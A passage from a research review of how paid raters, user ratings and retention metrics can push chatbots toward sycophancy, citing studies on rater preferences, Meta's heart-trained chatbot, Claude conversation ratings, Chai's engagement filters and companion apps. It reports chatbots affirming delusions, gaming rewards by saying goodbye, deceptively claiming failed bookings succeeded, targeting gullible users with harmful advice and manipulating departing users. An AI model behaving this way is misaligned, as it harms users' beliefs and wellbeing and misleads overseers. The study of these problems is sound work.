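The datasets differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of who judges. Compared with HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena has a smaller share of valid claims, more invalid ones, and many more users who seem closed to disagreement. Chatbot Arena's two answers usually come from different models, so the more agreeable answer may also be better or worse written. The instructions also differed, and HH-RLHF's workers played the part of the user, so they weren't judging entirely as outsiders.

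A cleaner test would collect two labels for each pair of replies, one from the person who wrote the prompt and one from a stranger given the same instructions, but none of these datasets includes both.

### Warm wording and false premises

People often ask for advice without making a claim that can be checked. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studies these conversations and defines social sycophancy as excessive protection of the user's "face", the self-image he wants to maintain. The paper compares the preferred and rejected replies to 1,404 requests for personal advice from three preference datasets (PRISM, LMSYS-Chat-1M and UltraFeedback).

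Preferred replies contained more emotional validation and more indirect, hedged language. They were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the situation, or to suggest ways of coping when the user needed to act. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report that a later version of the study, covering four datasets, again found slightly higher rates of social sycophancy in preferred replies. One of the four, UltraFeedback, uses labels from AI models rather than people, but it supplied only 99 of the 1,404 requests.

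*FIGS* (2026), a paper on measuring sycophancy over several turns, gives a reason to be careful with the finding about emotional validation. It points out that Cheng and colleagues' measure counts any acknowledgement of the user's feelings, including one that opens a correct and independent reply. Suppose a chatbot tells the man with the encryption formula that it must be frustrating when nobody takes his work seriously, then shows him why the formula fails. The measure counts that reply as validating. A rater who prefers it to a cold correction is rewarding kindness and may not want the man's belief affirmed.

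The result on framing is more relevant to unusual beliefs, because accepting a user's framing can mean accepting a false premise. Preferred replies didn't accept the user's framing more often, which is mildly reassuring. However, when Cheng and colleagues tested eight chatbots on a separate set of advice questions, the chatbots accepted the user's framing in 90% of replies, compared with 60% for people. If raters mostly see pairs in which both replies accept the premise, they can't reward a reply that questions it. The data would then show no preference for accepting false premises, but training wouldn't discourage it either.

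### Whether raters could teach a chatbot to affirm delusions

There is a good argument that paid raters are unlikely to teach chatbots to affirm delusions, since they almost never share the belief and have no personal stake in the answer. The crowdworkers in Sharma and colleagues' experiment tended to prefer well-explained corrections even without internet access. In HH-RLHF, the preference for agreement was weak on high-stakes claims, where it would do the most damage.

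Raters also rarely see such conversations. Claims about the user appeared in 13.3% of the HH-RLHF examples that Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded, or about 2,400 conversations, but at most 100 comparisons involved unsupported claims of this kind, which would include many grandiose beliefs. This isn't a full count, because the grader would class some delusions as unverifiable. Community Alignment did have enough of these comparisons to report, and its annotators tended to choose the less agreeable reply.

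The argument is weaker for users who think a chatbot is conscious. Claims about AI appeared in 6.2% of the graded HH-RLHF examples and 8.9% of those from Chatbot Arena, more than 1,000 conversations in each. Many may have been ordinary remarks about what a chatbot can do, but raters did see the topic. Many people are unsure about it, and raters in both datasets tended to prefer the more agreeable reply when the claim was contested. On this topic, raters might have directly rewarded a chatbot for agreeing with the user.

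Raters can also contribute to sycophancy by failing to discourage it when it comes from another source. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began. The sycophancy persisted through training, and they reason that a reward model that strongly penalized it would have removed it.

Researchers disagree about how early in training sycophancy appears. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Models that had only been through pretraining, where they learn to predict text, rarely dropped an answer because the user objected, but every version with further training sometimes did. Yang and colleagues found high rates of a similar behaviour even in models that had only been pretrained. The two teams used different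 tests, and such models are hard to score because they often give garbled answers in conversation. Raters could be partly responsible for sycophancy persisting even if they didn't introduce it.

### How a general lesson could carry over

The most serious objection to this argument is that a reward model also scores replies to prompts that no rater saw. Shapira and colleagues suggest that it can learn a general rule that "agreement is good". After reinforcement learning, the chatbot would then agree with the man with the encryption formula, even though every rater would have recognised his claim as false.

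Raters can teach a reward model to favour agreement without making any mistakes. If nine in ten users in a dataset are right, and raters always choose the reply that fits the facts, the agreeing reply wins nine times out of ten. A reward model that can't tell which users are right can still predict 90% of the choices by favouring agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise the same worry about preference datasets with many valid claims, where raters may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach the model a broader link between agreement and reward.

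A better reward model would learn to favour agreement only when the user is right. Whether it does so probably depends on how well it can assess the user's claim. It may recognise a common error about muscle and fat but be less reliable on thirty pages of home-made mathematics. There it would have to rely on superficial clues, such as tone, fluency and whether the reply takes the user's side. If so, the rule of favouring agreement would have the most influence on elaborate private theories, which raters almost never label.

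Sharma and colleagues found some evidence that a reward model can contain the information needed to prefer less sycophantic replies without making full use of it in its ordinary scores. When they placed a short exchange before each conversation, in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed, Claude 2's reward model selected less sycophantic replies.

Even so, such a reward model did limited harm. Sharma and colleagues told a chatbot to be sycophantic, then used Claude 2's reward model to choose among its 4,096 replies. The chosen reply was truthful more often than without this selection. On the hardest misconceptions, though, the chosen reply still agreed with the user about 75% of the time. A judge that always preferred the truth would have reduced that to about 25%, the share of cases where the chatbot had produced no truthful reply.

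Shapira and colleagues' measurements also count against a simple rule that agreement is rewarded, since the public reward models they tested scored correcting the user higher on most prompts. Those prompts were mainly about trivia and common misconceptions, where a reward model has a fair chance of identifying the right answer.

Nobody has yet shown that paid raters' labels on ordinary claims make a chatbot affirm delusional ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined the labels but didn't train a model on them. A direct test would train one reward model on the original HH-RLHF and another on a version in which users are right and wrong equally often. It would then compare how the two models score replies to grandiose theories and claims of machine consciousness. If the first scored the affirming replies clearly higher, that would be good evidence that raters' labels can encourage a chatbot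 to affirm beliefs the raters themselves would have rejected.

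## What users reward when they rate their own conversations

Paid raters almost never see the private theories that people discuss with chatbots. The people who hold those theories read every reply, and many products let them rate it. Unlike a paid rater, a user knows what he meant by his question and whether the answer solved his problem, but he may also badly want his theory to be true.

### From a click to a score

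Few users rate responses, so a company trains a user-signal model on the ratings it gets and uses the model to score the unrated responses. Han and colleagues trained theirs to predict whether a user would give a response a heart, based on the response, the latest prompt and up to ten earlier turns of the conversation. Because hearts are rare, the researchers oversampled responses with hearts until these made up a tenth of the training examples.

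The model scored a response that had received a heart above one that hadn't about 85% of the time. But the two responses came from different conversations, so some of that accuracy may come from recognising users in a good mood. Recognising mood doesn't affect what the chatbot learns to say to a given message, because it adds the same amount to the score of every possible reply, which leaves their probabilities unchanged. Training depends on how the model ranks different replies to the same message, but a user normally sees and rates only one.

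Han and colleagues tested how much this matters by keeping only one reply from each pair in Anthropic's helpfulness data, marked as good or bad. A reward model trained on these single replies was only about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred reply than one trained on full pairs. That's encouraging, but every label in this test came from a crowdworker who had been asked for a verdict, whereas a missing heart in real product data usually means the user didn't bother to rate the reply.

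People who rate also differ from people who don't. Anthropic, whose Claude chatbot has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, points out that people are more likely to rate conversations that were very helpful or very bad. Rating also shares the full text of the conversation with the company, which might deter people who think their conversations contain valuable secrets. Nie and colleagues found further biases in the thumbs-up data from Meta's character chatbots.

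In an invented example, 1,000 people with mistaken theories each receive a correction. Four give it a thumbs-up, six give it a thumbs-down, and 600 of the others accept it without rating it. Another 1,000 people receive an affirmation, which gets 18 thumbs-up and two thumbs-down. If the company counts only the replies that were rated, the correction has 40% approval and the affirmation 90%. If it counts thumbs-up per reply, the figures are 0.4% and 1.8%. The 600 people who changed their minds don't raise the correction's score under either method.

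### What Meta's chatbot learned from hearts

Han and colleagues used their heart score to train versions of a chatbot based on Llama 3. Every version gave a weight of 0.7 to a helpfulness score and 0.3 to a safety score, both learned from annotators' labels. Only the weight on the heart score varied. The chatbot generated four replies to each prompt, and training reinforced the one that scored best. They then compared the versions in an A/B test, with at least a million prompts for each.

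| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts from users | n/a | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is an increase from 1,000 to about 1,280 hearts per million prompts. The moderate version's gain is less certain, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 to 187 extra hearts per million. The confidence intervals for both gains are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person may have sent many of them.

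The aggressive version's helpfulness score fell by 0.25, which on the Bradley–Terry scale means annotators would prefer the baseline's reply about 56% of the time.

The tone of replies changed most visibly. They became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

The chatbot also began to say goodbye when the user wasn't leaving. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The user-signal model learned this pattern, and the aggressive version of the chatbot learned to exploit it. In one conversation, it repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. A reward for keeping the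 conversation going would presumably have discouraged this.

Han and colleagues found that the heart score distinguished poorly between factual and non-factual responses, and concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style. A warm endorsement of the encryption formula and an equally warm correction might therefore score about the same. But corrections are often less cheerful than endorsements, so a reward for cheerfulness could favour endorsement even if nobody rewarded the false claim itself. The study didn't measure whether the chatbot agreed more with false claims.

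The other rewards may not have offset this, because the team trained on each reward with its own set of prompts. A cheerful reply to a real user's message didn't also need a good helpfulness score. The safety reward was used on prompts with harmful intent, and a message about a bad encryption theory isn't obviously one of those. Han and colleagues suggest that future training could reward hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high.

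A company can also use the heart score to choose which model to launch. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average score on 10,000 fixed prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. Han and colleagues propose blocking releases that score badly, provided the company also checks factuality, safety and other qualities. A version that corrected users more often could score badly just because it sounded less positive. OpenAI also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a training reward in the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in 2025.

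### Ratings of real conversations with Claude

More direct evidence about false beliefs comes from Claude's users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model first screened out conversations of little relevance, such as routine technical work. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest for "disempowerment potential", meaning the potential to give users false beliefs, replace their value judgements with the chatbot's, or lead them to act against their own values.

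Of these, reality distortion potential is the closest to affirming an unusual belief. The frequencies below come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Level | What the chatbot does | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| None | Gives accurate information and corrects misunderstandings | Nearly all |
| Mild | Flatters the user or lets a minor factual error pass | About 1 in 60 |
| Moderate | Validates a questionable belief, fails to challenge a misperception, or gives biased information | About 1 in 245 |
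| Severe | Confirms a delusional belief or supplies fabricated information | About 1 in 1,300 |

About 7,200 conversations involved moderate or severe distortion. Sycophantic validation was the most common cause, and outright fabrication was rare. Typically the user asked for confirmation, Claude gave it, and the user built on it, so the distortion grew as the conversation went on. In one group of conversations, which ran from about 25 to more than 200 exchanges, Claude agreed that users were time-travellers, cosmic warriors or divine incarnations.

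Sharma, McCain and colleagues applied the same classification to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than rated conversations as a whole. So did conversations with the potential to distort value judgements or actions. The pattern was consistent across subject areas, so differences between subjects, such as personal chats and frustrating coding sessions, don't seem to explain it.

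The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. Approval was well below the baseline when users seemed to have acted against their own values or made judgements that weren't really theirs, but it stayed above the baseline when they seemed to have adopted a false belief.

This contrast is only suggestive, because the way the researchers identified harm explains part of it. For actions and value judgements, the signs of harm often included regret, and people who regret following a chatbot's advice are unlikely to give it a thumbs-up. For false beliefs, the signs included grateful remarks such as "you've opened my eyes". Still, the result shows that people can adopt a false belief and be pleased with the conversation that led them to it. In the December sample, these included beliefs about coordinated surveillance and AI consciousness. Some of the people who held them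 ended relationships or prepared public announcements, and most expressed continued belief rather than regret.

The ratings don't show how the same users would have responded to a correction. Someone who has spent a hundred messages developing a theory with Claude probably likes Claude already, and might have given a thoughtful correction a thumbs-up too. The researchers also treated each rating as applying to the whole conversation, so a thumbs-up may have had little to do with the affirmation. This study compares different conversations, unlike the reward gap, which is measured between replies to the same message.

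The classification is also imprecise. Claude Opus 4.5 was within one level of the human rating in over 95% of test cases, but a one-level error can move a conversation from mild to moderate, and so into the group whose user ratings the researchers compared with the baseline.

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose during 2025, but Sharma, McCain and colleagues can't say why. One possibility is that better models make fewer simple mistakes, so users send fewer complaints and a growing share of ratings comes from personal conversations. If so, a company that trained on ratings would learn increasingly from personal conversations even if nobody's preferences had changed.

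### Whether the reward model shares the users' preference

Sharma, McCain and colleagues then tested whether a reward model (their term is "preference model") would encourage the same behaviour. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations in which the user's last message invited a disempowering reply, for instance by asking for validation of a claim. They kept the 360 that most reliably drew disempowering replies from a smaller model instructed to produce them.

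Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each of these prompts, and Opus 4.5 judged which were disempowering. The researchers used a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the best reply from increasingly large groups. The share of disempowering replies among its picks did not change substantially as the groups grew. For comparison, the researchers tried one selector that always avoided disempowering replies and another that always chose them.

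This preference model therefore did not strongly favor disempowering replies on average, which is better than the raw thumbs data would suggest, but it also did little to discourage them. An average can hide a preference for affirmation on some prompts and for correction on others, as Shapira and colleagues found with public reward models.

The test covered more than false beliefs. If a user asked for a moral verdict, a direct answer counted as disempowering, although many people would reasonably prefer it to a reply that told them to consult their own values. The grader also sometimes gave replies different labels for no apparent reason.

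### Asking everyone to rate

Experiments can avoid the selection bias in voluntary ratings by asking every participant for a rating. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two such experiments on quarrels between people.

In the first study, 804 participants imagined themselves as the writer of one of four posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged each writer to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had disagreed. Each participant read a reply that either took the writer's side or agreed with the forum.

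In the second, 800 participants described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the participant's actions as justified and another to treat them as unjustified.

| Sycophantic version compared with the other | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the response | +9% | +9% |
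| Trust in the chatbot's ability and reliability | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in its morality and integrity | +6% | +9% |
| Stated likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +13% | +13% |
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |

These are percentage differences in average scores on seven- or eight-point scales, so a 9% difference in quality is only about half a point. The differences remained when the researchers controlled for personality, attitudes towards AI and other traits. A later version of the paper, published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), covers three experiments with 2,405 participants. It also found that even one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to take responsibility and repair the relationship.

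The second experiment doesn't measure how much people prefer flattery to a fair reply, because the other chatbot was instructed to treat the participant's behaviour as unjustified, whatever the facts were. The researchers had deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts, so some participants had probably behaved reasonably and were right to think that this chatbot was giving them poor advice. The first experiment has less of this problem, because outsiders had judged the writer to be wrong.

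The two experiments also bear on Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that people prefer agreement more strongly when they judge answers to their own prompts. The gap in rated quality was 9% both for people's own conflicts and for imagined ones, whereas one might expect a larger gap for their own if having a personal stake made a big difference. This is weak evidence against the conjecture, because one group read a single message while the other had a long conversation, and the opposing replies also differed.

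Participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair, at about the same rate as for the other chatbot. So a user who gives a high rating may believe the assessment was impartial, rather than knowingly enjoying flattery. If so, asking users to rate honesty instead of satisfaction would be less likely to fix the problem.

### What happens when a few users reward harmful replies

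A 9% difference in quality ratings might still be enough to produce a chatbot that encourages delusions. A chatbot can learn harmful replies even when most users don't reward them, as *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed with simulated users.

Researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained for safety, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing users. The training method needs only single replies marked good or bad, and the researchers repeated it over several rounds, collecting new conversations each time. In one setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as returning to drugs. In others, they asked political questions, sought advice about a risky decision, or tried to book a ticket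 with a tool that always failed.

When every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds. It encouraged drug use and violence, agreed with extreme political views, and told people that failed bookings had gone through. This is surprising because the original model rarely did most of these things. But some acceptable replies are slightly more encouraging than others, and Williams and colleagues suggest that their method was good at detecting these small differences. Repeated training could then push the model much further.

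The team next changed the therapy users so that only 2% rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour. The background descriptions of these users hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users and to give everyone else appropriate advice. It did this even when the descriptions didn't say that these users were gullible, as long as something distinguished them from the rest.

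Such a small group is enough because a chatbot can raise its average rating by treating that group differently. Suppose the sensible 98% of users rate good advice +1 and encouragement −1, and the other 2% do the opposite. A chatbot that gives everyone good advice averages 0.96, and one that encourages everyone averages −0.96. A chatbot that can tell the groups apart and gives each the response it prefers averages 1.00. The 98% still get good advice, so they have no reason to object, and the company sees a slight improvement in ratings.

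This also fits Shapira and colleagues' formula. If a message or its history shows that the user is likely to reward agreement, the reward gap on that prompt can be positive even if the average gap is strongly negative. A chatbot is less able to tailor its reply to a paid rater, because the prompt usually contains no information about that person. Williams and colleagues note that raters who hold the conversation themselves, as Anthropic's early crowdworkers did, are an exception, because their messages can reveal something about them.

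The researchers mixed two public safety datasets into the training data, up to 75% of the total, but this did little to stop the harmful behaviour. It did improve the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which made the model look safer than it was. Those tests often failed to detect the harmful behaviour even without the added safety data. When only 2% of users rewarded harm, the trained model scored the same as the original.

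They also had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, reject harmful conversations before training. This often helped but had odd side effects. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful replies, but the model could still learn to produce such replies from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking people out of travelling, which was harder for the filter to detect.

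The main weakness of this experiment is that the researchers decided what the simulated users would reward, so it shows what training on such feedback can do but gives little evidence of how common the feedback is. Two later studies partly address this. Han and colleagues trained a chatbot on real users' heart reactions and found comparatively mild side effects, but they measured overall changes and would probably have missed it if the chatbot treated a small group of users differently. Sharma, McCain and colleagues found that some real users do approve of conversations that distort their beliefs, though their study doesn't show that training on ratings caused those conversations. Williams and colleagues also repeated their own experiment on Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, and found similar harm.

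### When users are good judges of a reply

Still, there is a strong case for letting users judge their own conversations. If a chatbot writes a program that crashes, the user finds out within minutes, whereas a contractor comparing two plausible programs may not run either of them. If the chatbot misunderstands a question, the person who asked may be the only one who notices. User ratings can also stop a chatbot from becoming needlessly argumentative, since Chatbot Arena's voters usually rejected answers that challenged them without good reason.

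Ratings can reveal harm that an outside judge would miss. A contractor might think a draft message to an ex-partner reads well, but a user who sends it and regrets it has better information. Approval was low for actions that users regretted, which suggests that some of this information reaches the company.

All these examples depend on the user noticing that something went wrong, such as a program crashing or an ex-partner blocking him. A false belief may never produce an event like that. The man with the encryption formula could at least try it on a published test number, if he is willing. Someone who believes his chatbot is conscious has no comparable test, and the chatbot's replies may be the main evidence he consults.

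He sees a correction as the chatbot's mistake and a thumbs-down as the proper way to report it. In the company's data, his click looks the same as one from a user whose chatbot wrongly disputed something true. To tell them apart, the user-signal model would have to determine whether the disputed claim was true, which Meta's heart score did poorly.

*Characterizing the spiral*, a paper on delusions associated with AI, suggests that feeling understood and validated can itself draw a person in, whatever the chatbot is validating. A user may give a thumbs-up because the conversation made him feel understood, even if he never considered whether the reply was true.

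## What retention and usage metrics reward

If 600 people accept a correction without rating it, the company can still count how many come back the next day. The count doesn't show whether they return because the answer worked, because it failed and they needed another, or out of habit.

### Three ways for usage to shape a chatbot

A company can train a model on user behavior to predict which replies will lead to another message or a visit the next day, then reward the chatbot for those replies during training. It can also use these predictions to choose which of several candidate replies the user sees or which replies become training examples. Or it can compare versions of the chatbot in an A/B test and launch the one that people use most.

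Rewards and filters need a score for every reply, so they work best with measures that are available quickly, such as whether the user writes again. A launch decision needs only one figure per version, so the company can wait a month and count how many people still use the chatbot.

There are few published examples of chatbots trained with usage as a direct reward. Han and colleagues listed users continuing a conversation or returning the next day as possible signals for Meta's chatbot, but chose the heart emoji partly because its meaning is clearer.

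### Chai's experiment with replies that keep people talking

The best-documented early case of filtering comes from Chai Research, whose app lets people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) labeled replies based on what users did, to avoid the cost of paid raters. One label counted a reply as good if the user kept talking and bad if the conversation ended soon after. Another counted a reply as bad if the user pressed the button for a different one.

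They trained small user-signal models to predict these labels. The chatbot, a 6-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on novels, wrote four replies to each message, and the app showed the user the one with the highest score. The chatbot stayed the same. Separate groups of new users talked to each version for 30 days, and the table compares them with a group that saw unfiltered replies.

| What the user-signal model predicted | Conversation length | Replies regenerated | Users still active on day 30 |
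|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10 in 100 new users had stayed without the filter, about 13 would have stayed with the best one. The retention figures have a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the last two rows may not really differ.

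Predicting whether users would continue produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. Avoiding replies that users rejected hardly lengthened conversations, yet it roughly doubled the retention gain. So replies that prolong a conversation don't necessarily bring users back later. Pressing the button for another reply is similar to giving a thumbs-down, which suggests that much of the benefit came from removing replies people disliked.

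Irvine and colleagues also trained models to predict star ratings, which lengthened conversations by 1–10%, depending on the number of stars targeted. Predicting whether the user would continue the conversation produced a much larger gain, as one would expect, since continuation is nearly the same thing as conversation length, the measure of success.

On its blog, Chai Research calls day-30 retention its "north star metric" and describes conversation length as an approximation that is easier to measure. In the 30-day experiment, the filter that did best on length did worst on retention, so choosing by length would have led to the wrong version. The company still kept using both kinds of signal. Its timeline says that in June 2023 it deployed a larger model, trained on 100 million signals, to reduce regenerated replies and lengthen sessions.

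The experiment didn't measure whether the chosen replies agreed with users more. Most of the conversations were entertainment, where there may be no false claim to correct. On a general-purpose chatbot, the regeneration label could well favour replies that agree with the user. If the man with the encryption formula dislikes a correction, he can regenerate the reply until he gets one that agrees with him, and each regeneration labels the rejected correction as a bad reply.

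### A later test that included agreement

The more recent paper *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) looks at agreement directly. It optimised a chatbot for different mixtures of behavioural signals and checked how each mixture changed predicted retention. Optimising for predicted long-term retention itself achieved less than half the gain of the best mixture. This fits the view that retention is too distant from any single reply to be a good training reward.

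The mixture's relational signals accounted for 97% of its total gain, and an objective based only on user agreement achieved 95% of the gain from those signals. The paper treats this as the sycophancy effect found in earlier studies. With signals borrowed from therapy, users showed more insight and wrote longer messages, but their mood was worse and predicted retention barely changed.

This is the closest published evidence that a company could make its chatbot sycophantic by pursuing retention. However, a model predicted the retention, which wasn't measured in real users. If people who already like a product tend to have agreeable conversations, the model could learn to associate agreement with returning even if agreement doesn't bring anyone back. Filtering replies for agreement would then raise predicted retention without changing how many users return.

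### Choosing a launch by retention

Suppose a company has eight candidate versions of a chatbot and launches the one with the highest retention. None was rewarded for validating users, but by chance some do so more than others. If validation and retention have a correlation of 0.5 across the candidates, a version one standard deviation above average on retention will, on average, be half a standard deviation above average on validation.

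If retention follows a bell curve, the candidate with the highest retention out of eight will be, on average, 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation between retention and validation is 0.5, the company that launches this candidate should expect it to be about 0.5 × 1.42 = 0.71 standard deviations more validating than the average candidate. It will be more validating than average in nearly four cases out of five.

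| Candidates tested | Extra validation if the correlation is 0.25 | Extra validation if the correlation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14 SD | 0.28 SD |
| 4 | 0.26 SD | 0.51 SD |
| 8 | 0.36 SD | 0.71 SD |
| 20 | 0.47 SD | 0.93 SD |

How much this matters depends on how much the candidates differ. If they affirm false claims 20% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of four percentage points, the launched version's expected rate is just under 23%. If the standard deviation is half a point, the increase would be too small for users to notice.

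The effect could build up over several launches. If each new set of candidates starts from the last winner and varies as much as before, four launches would add nearly three standard deviations. But A/B tests are noisy, and if half the variation in measured retention is chance, the expected rise from one launch falls from 0.71 to about 0.5 standard deviations.

More validating versions of a chatbot can retain users for reasons other than validation, such as faster responses. Irvine and colleagues found that adding one second of delay shortened conversations by 3% and adding two seconds shortened them by 6%. A company that launches the fastest version because people use it more also gets whatever other traits that version has.

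The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and the result depends entirely on it. If users get tired of flattery and leave, the correlation is negative and the same procedure selects a less validating chatbot. Companies could estimate the correlation by testing every candidate for sycophancy before its A/B test, but nobody seems to have published an estimate. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study said they were more likely to return to a sycophantic chatbot. This is some evidence of a positive correlation, though weaker than a month of observed behaviour would be. OpenAI considered return rates, among other data, before launching the GPT-4o update it later withdrew, and Meta has reported engagement results for a long series of chatbot versions.

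### What happens when users say goodbye

Replies that people don't enjoy can also increase usage. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied what companion chatbots do when a user tries to leave. The researchers had GPT-4o play the user in 200 short conversations on each of six popular apps, and sent a goodbye after four exchanges. Two of the researchers then judged whether the chatbot's answer was emotionally manipulative.

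On five of the six apps studied, chatbots tried to keep the user from leaving in 37.4% of their replies to a goodbye. They told him he was leaving too soon, hinted at something he would miss, claimed they would suffer, or role-played grabbing him by the arm. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The chatbot on the sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, never did this.

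These figures don't show what caused the behaviour. It might come from optimising for usage, but an app's designers could also have written it into the model's instructions. A model trained on romantic fiction might also do it without being instructed to. Chai, which had published its method for keeping users talking, had the lowest rate of the five apps.

De Freitas and colleagues then measured the effect on 1,161 participants, who talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and sent a goodbye, after which they could leave or keep chatting. When the chatbot replied with a plain farewell, participants sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for 16 seconds. When it said it wanted to tell them one more thing, they sent an average of 3.6 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. The largest reported increase was 14-fold. All five manipulative farewells increased the time spent and the number of messages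 and words.

People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger, and enjoyment didn't explain the effect. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which participants had written back, and in three quarters of them the participant repeated that they were leaving. Some were being polite, while others objected. Meta's ten-minute measure of continuation would count one participant's objection, "Are you threatening me?", as a success.

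It is less clear whether people resent this later. A different group of 1,137 people each read one of the farewells and rated, on a 100-point scale, how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 for a neutral farewell, 70 when the chatbot begged the user not to abandon it, and 74 when it described grabbing the user's arm. The promise of one more thing, the tactic that had kept people talking longest, averaged 43, which was not significantly different from the neutral farewell.

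A company that watches retention might therefore drop the clinging and the threats but keep the teasing. This conclusion is tentative because the raters only imagined using the app, and nobody checked whether the participants in the live experiment would have come back. A few of those participants later complained on Reddit that the chatbot was "clingy" and "possessive".

The teasing is also the tactic most relevant to unusual beliefs. A chatbot could keep the encryption theorist talking by ending each reply with another implication he hasn't considered, without ever saying that his formula works. De Freitas and colleagues didn't test anything like this.

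### How people can use a product more and benefit less

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains why usage can mislead even a company that only wants happy users. It compares the company to a host who refills a bowl of crisps after a guest empties it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away. An empty salad bowl would have been better evidence that the guest wanted more.

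Their model divides a user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and counts only the reflective self's preferences as what the user really wants. The user looks at one item after another, such as posts or videos. Each item is worth v on average for as long as he wants to be there, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. After each item, there is a probability q that he still wants more. There is also a probability p that the item triggers an impulse to continue whether he wants to or not, a quality the paper calls "moreishness". If he decides to visit at all, the averages are:

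items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the part of the visit that he wants. The second covers the part after he has had enough, when he gains nothing and loses W per item. He knows roughly how visits turn out, so he stays away if the net benefit is negative.

For example, take v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, and let only p change.

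| Chance of an impulse to continue (p) | Average items viewed | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 | Almost 10 | Almost 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (he quits) | 0 |

A company that sees only the middle column would conclude that things were improving until the user suddenly left. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when only p varies, the value of p that produces the most usage leaves the user with no net benefit. Raising v or q instead would have made the user better off, and raising q would also have made visits longer. The company therefore can't tell from session length alone which change it has made.

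In the model, usage can also mislead when users aren't acting on impulse. People may stay longer because the product takes longer to give them what they came for, as when a series of videos replaces one short one. A chatbot that spreads an answer over six messages would have the same effect. But if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, choosing content to increase usage is close to choosing it for the user's benefit.

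Kleinberg and colleagues had feeds in mind, whereas a chatbot user has to write something to continue. When the researchers extend their model to products in which people choose each next item, choosing interrupts the impulse to continue. That suggests chatbots might be easier to stop using than video feeds, although a reply that ends with an offer the user can accept by typing "yes" removes most of the interruption.

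The model has a more serious limitation when applied to unusual beliefs, because it measures harm by what the user wants on reflection. The man with the encryption formula may think carefully about how he spends his evenings and decide that it is the best use of his time. He will believe he is benefiting until he discovers that the formula doesn't work. The conflict between impulse and reflection explains late nights on a companion app better than it explains a sincere false belief.

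### Heavy use and wellbeing

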